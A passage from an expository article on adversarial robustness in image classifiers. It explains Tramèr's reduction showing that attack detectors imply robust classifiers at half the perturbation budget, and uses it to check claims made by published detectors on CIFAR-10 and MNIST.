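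- The detector accepted x̂ and gave it the wrong label. The detector then fails on x, since x̂ is well within ε.
- The detector rejected x̂, and the search found an accepted input x′ with the wrong label. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so the detector makes a mistake within ε of x.
- The search found no accepted input. The clean image x lies within ε/2 of x̂, so the detector must have rejected x too, and rejecting a clean image counts as an error.

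Whenever the classifier fails on an image at ε/2, the detector therefore fails on the same image at ε.

A one-dimensional example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose inputs lie on a line, with clean cats at 0 and clean dogs at 10. The detector labels everything up to 1 "cat" and everything from 9 upwards "dog", and rejects everything in between. It is robust at ε = 8, because an attacker who moves a cat by 8 only reaches the rejected zone. If the attacker moves a cat by 4, the detector rejects the point and the classifier searches from 0 to 8. The only accepted points in that range are between 0 and 1, and all are labelled "cat". If the attacker moves the cat by 5, the search runs from 1 to 9 and may return either label. No classifier could do better at that point, because a dog moved by 5 ends up in the same place.

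Error-correcting codes have the same property. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two of the three bits, the receiver sees a mixture and detects the error. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer of the two valid messages. Two flips can turn 000 into 110, which is nearer to 111. In general, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Clean images correspond to the valid messages, and the perturbation to the flipped bits.

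Searching among images is much harder than searching on a line. Within 4/255 of a CIFAR-10 image, each of the 3,072 values has up to nine possible settings, so there can be about 10^2931 images. Nobody knows an efficient method that is sure to find one that the detector accepts, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier. But the construction needs no extra training data, which affects how to interpret the check.

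The theorem also carries some known limits on classifiers over to detectors. If no classifier for a task can get its robust error below a certain level at ε, whatever its computing power, then no equally accurate detector can do so at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 at this point, but the theorem gives 2ε.)

### Building a detector from a classifier

The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can check every input within ε/2 of the one it receives. If the classifier gives them all the same label, the detector returns that label. Otherwise, it rejects the input it received.

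Suppose that this detector accepts an attacked input x̂ within ε of x and gives it the wrong label. Everything within ε/2 of x̂ must then have that wrong label. The midpoint between x and x̂ lies within ε/2 of both, so the classifier mislabels a point within ε/2 of x and was not robust there. (This argument needs a midpoint, which exists under the usual norms but not under every measure of distance.)

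The detector rejects a correctly classified clean image if some perturbation within ε/2 would change its label, so its accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. For example, a classifier with 94% clean accuracy and 74% robust accuracy at 8/255 would become a detector for 16/255 that rejects about 20% of the clean images the classifier labels correctly.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, turned this construction into a working defence. They replaced the exhaustive search with ten steps of PGD and shrank the search radius to 0.0055, about 1.4/255, so that the detector would reject only about 5% of the clean images it would otherwise label correctly. With this smaller radius, even an exact search would guarantee, by the argument above, only that the detector does as well at 8/255 as the underlying classifier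 does at 6.6/255, instead of at 4/255. Under a collection of attacks designed for the defence, the best version had a robust accuracy with detection of 57.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Chen and colleagues also proved that, for two classes, no other way of rejecting inputs can improve on the factor of two in every case.

### Making the comparison

Few papers report robust accuracy with detection, so the reader usually has to estimate it. An image counts as a failure if the classifier mislabels the clean version, if the detector flags the clean version, or if an attack gets through. Adding the three rates gives an upper limit on failures, and hence

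$$\text{robust accuracy with detection}\ \ge\ 1-(\text{false positives}+\text{missed attacks}+\text{clean error})$$

All three rates must refer to the same threshold and dataset, and the missed attacks must also refer to a stated budget. The true robust accuracy may be higher than the calculated figure, because the sum of the rates counts some images twice, such as those the classifier mislabels and the detector also flags. The reader then looks up the best robust accuracy of any classifier on the same dataset, in the same norm, at half the budget. If the detector's figure is higher, its designers have either made a breakthrough in robust classification or overestimated their detector.

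One example is a detector that Raghuram and colleagues presented in 2021. On CIFAR-10, it had a clean error of 5%, a false positive rate of 20% and a missed-attack rate of 19% for L2 perturbations of up to 4.0. These figures imply a classifier with a robust accuracy of 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56% at 2.0, where the best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 10%. Raghuram and colleagues had tested their detector with a defence-aware attack, so the comparison can raise doubts about a claim even when such a test has been done. Their MNIST test allowed L2 changes of up to 8.9, more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could therefore often submit a clean digit of another class, yet the detector missed no more than 5% of the designers' attacks, which suggests that those attacks were far from the strongest possible.

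### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the comparison to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. The table shows three of these and one of the two exceptions.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
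| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Network invariant checking | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | At least 96% | 85% |
| Noise test of Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |

The gap between the figure a detection claim implies and the best classifier's figure varies widely. For one ImageNet detector, the implied figure was 7% and the best classifier's was 5%, a difference too small to mean much. For the MNIST detector of Raghuram and colleagues, the implied figure was 74% and the best classifier's was 0%.

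Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as if they described the worst case. The comparison casts doubt only on worst-case claims, so it doesn't count against a designer who claimed only to catch certain attacks. But anyone who reads such a result as protection against every attack within the budget is making a worst-case claim, and has to account for the robust classifier that claim implies.

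The noise test shows that a detection claim can pass this check and still be badly wrong. Its figure of 66% is well below the alarm level of 79%, yet the attack that imitates clean logits later got about 98% of its examples past the test. The figure was probably modest because Roth and colleagues had also tried a stronger attack of their own, which the noise test caught only 71.4% of the time. That attack was strong enough to bring the figure below the alarm level, but far too weak to show how poorly the detector really performs.

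### Detectors with mathematical guarantees

Some defences come with a proof that no perturbation within the budget can succeed on a given image. Later attacks cannot lower the accuracy certified this way, so it allows a cleaner comparison.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues certified a robust accuracy of 39% for a CIFAR-10 classifier at a perturbation budget of 4/255. By the converse theorem, a slow detector could reach 39% at 8/255. In 2021, Sheikholeslami and colleagues published an efficient detector with a certified robust accuracy with detection of 37% at 8/255. When both budgets are doubled, the classifier reaches 33% at 8/255 and the detector reaches 32% at 16/255.

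Tramèr takes this close match as evidence that, with current methods, detection roughly doubles the perturbation budget a defense can handle. The evidence is limited because it rests on two pairs of figures from the same two projects. Extra computation also helps with certification, since in principle one can certify any robust classifier by checking every perturbed image. A certified detector that beat the best certified classifier at half the detector's budget would therefore be less surprising than an uncertified detector that did the same.

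### The Deflection detector

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* reports a false positive rate of 5%, an undetected rate of 28.9% under the designers' own defence-aware attack, and a clean accuracy of 92.6%, which means a clean error of 7.4%. The bound gives

$$100-5-28.9-7.4=58.7\%$$

This is about 20 percentage points below the 79% that classifiers reached at 4/255 in 2021, so the comparison gives no reason to doubt the claim. Even if every false alarm and every clean error fell on an image where the attack also succeeded, the result would be 71.1%, still below 79%.

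The undetected rate is the right quantity for this sum, because robust accuracy with detection also counts a perturbation as a failure only if it leads to a wrong label that the detector accepts.

The 58.7% bound is an estimate for one attack, not a worst case, because the designers probably aimed at one random target per image. If trying all nine wrong labels succeeded on 45% of the images instead of 28.9%, the bound would fall to 42.6%, and a better attack would lower it further.

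If the Deflection detector's designers had reported only the Carlini-Wagner attack, with its undetected rate of 4.6%, the same calculation would have given 83.0%, above the 79%. The comparison is rough because that attack limits the L2 size of the change to the image, not the largest change to a pixel. Still, it suggests that the detector passes this check largely because its designers attacked it themselves and published the result.

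### Robust classifiers since 2021

The best robust classifiers have improved. *RobustBench*, a public ranking by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a top robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, achieved by a classifier from Bartoldson and colleagues with 93.68% accuracy on clean images. The newest entries in this table date from 2024, so later work may have raised the figure.

For a detector tested at 8/255, the comparison needs classifier accuracy at 4/255, but the table has no column for that budget. The top classifier's accuracy there must lie between its 73.7% at 8/255 and its 93.7% on clean images. The 2021 classifiers scored about 88.5% on clean images, 79% at 4/255 and about 64% at 8/255, so their accuracy at 4/255 was a little above the midpoint of the other two. If the newer classifier follows the same pattern, it should reach roughly 85%. Rejecting a claim on this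 basis would require downloading the classifier and measuring its accuracy at 4/255.

A higher reference value makes the comparison more lenient. A claim of 82% at 8/255 would have looked suspicious in 2021 but might not today, even though the detector would be no better. The 96% implied for network invariant checking at 4/255 still looks implausible because it exceeds even the new classifier's accuracy on clean images.

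The ranking also allows a comparison at the full budget of 8/255. A classifier that never rejects an input is a detector with no false alarms, so a useful detector should beat the classifier's robust accuracy. In 2019, a classifier by Carmon and colleagues reached 59.5%, about the same as the Deflection detector's 58.7%. The detector had somewhat higher clean accuracy and did not train on attacks. The top classifier in the table is now 15 percentage points ahead of the detector.

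### Could the slow classifier be real?

An alarm doesn't prove that a claim is false. A slow classifier with the implied robustness might exist, and in a weak sense everyone already believes that one does, because people easily recognise slightly perturbed images. But the theorem also shows how to build the classifier from the detector, with no additional training data. For a claim that raises an alarm to be true, extra computation used only when labelling an image must therefore make up for whatever today's classifiers lack.

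Most of the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for an artificial task, robust classification needs more training examples than ordinary classification, however much computing power is available. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, and the errors occur on new images. A counterexample would be slow to appear in the rankings, though, because Croce and colleagues do not accept defences that run an optimisation loop for each input, as the slow classifier would.

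*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) cites a 2022 evaluation by Croce and others of defences that do extra computation on each input. Under attacks designed for them, none of these defences did better than a fixed classifier, and all needed more computation.

Gluch and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. Under cryptographic assumptions, there is a task on which a defence that computes after seeing the input beats every defence that publishes a fixed model within the same training budget. But an input in this task can have many valid answers, and the attacker may submit any input, not just a slightly altered one. They state that Tramèr's reduction does not apply to their setting. The result therefore shows that extra computation can help in principle, but it does not make a suspiciously strong detection claim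 on CIFAR-10 more believable.

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the reduction to design a defence. Its system sees the whole batch of unlabelled test images, including any attacked ones, before labelling them, and it can reject inputs near a class boundary. In theory, adding rejection to seeing the batch triples the size of the perturbations the system can tolerate. The guarantee is incomplete because the procedure may find no classifier that meets its conditions. A practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That figure is not directly comparable with those for ordinary detectors, which have to be fixed before the attacker chooses the images.

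### Where the comparison does not work

The proof works only if the measure of distance obeys the triangle inequality. An adversarial patch changes one connected region of an image by as much as the attacker likes, and measuring its size by the number of pixels in that region breaks the inequality. Suppose one patch covers a 25-pixel square in the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 image, and another covers a 25-pixel square in the bottom right. A single square patch that covers both corners has to cover all 1,024 pixels. Two small changes can therefore add up to one that exceeds the budget, so the second case of the proof fails.

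The theorem also applies only to systems that output a class label, so it does not cover vision-language models. According to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), detecting attacks and answering correctly are equivalent for classification, where there are few possible outputs, but detection is provably harder for some tasks where the model generates its answer. A detector for such a model needs a different standard of comparison.

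Many papers report only AUROC, and Tramèr left them out because he could not get a useful bound from a single AUROC score. For very high scores, a simple argument does give one. If the true positive rate never exceeds the false positive rate by more than J, the area under the curve is at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2. Some threshold must therefore satisfy

$$\text{false positives}+\text{missed attacks}\ \le\ \sqrt{2\,(1-\mathrm{AUROC})}$$

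If a detector has an AUROC of 0.99, there is a threshold at which its false positive rate and missed-detection rate add up to no more than 14%. With a clean error of 5%, this implies a robust accuracy with detection of at least 81%, which is high enough to compare with the best robust classifiers. With an AUROC of 0.90 and the same clean error, the guaranteed accuracy is only about 50%, which is often too low to cast doubt on the detection claim.

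Robust accuracy with detection never counts rejecting a perturbed image as an error, however small the perturbation. Chen and colleagues object that rejecting a barely altered traffic sign can force a person to take over from a self-driving system. They tested an earlier detector on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.4. It rejected only 1.8% of clean digits and had a reported robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%, but for 99.3% of the test digits it rejected some perturbation no larger than 0.02. They propose counting a rejection as an error when the perturbation is no larger than a chosen fraction of the budget, and plotting accuracy against that fraction. At a fraction of one, every rejection counts as an error, and the measure becomes ordinary robust accuracy at the full budget.
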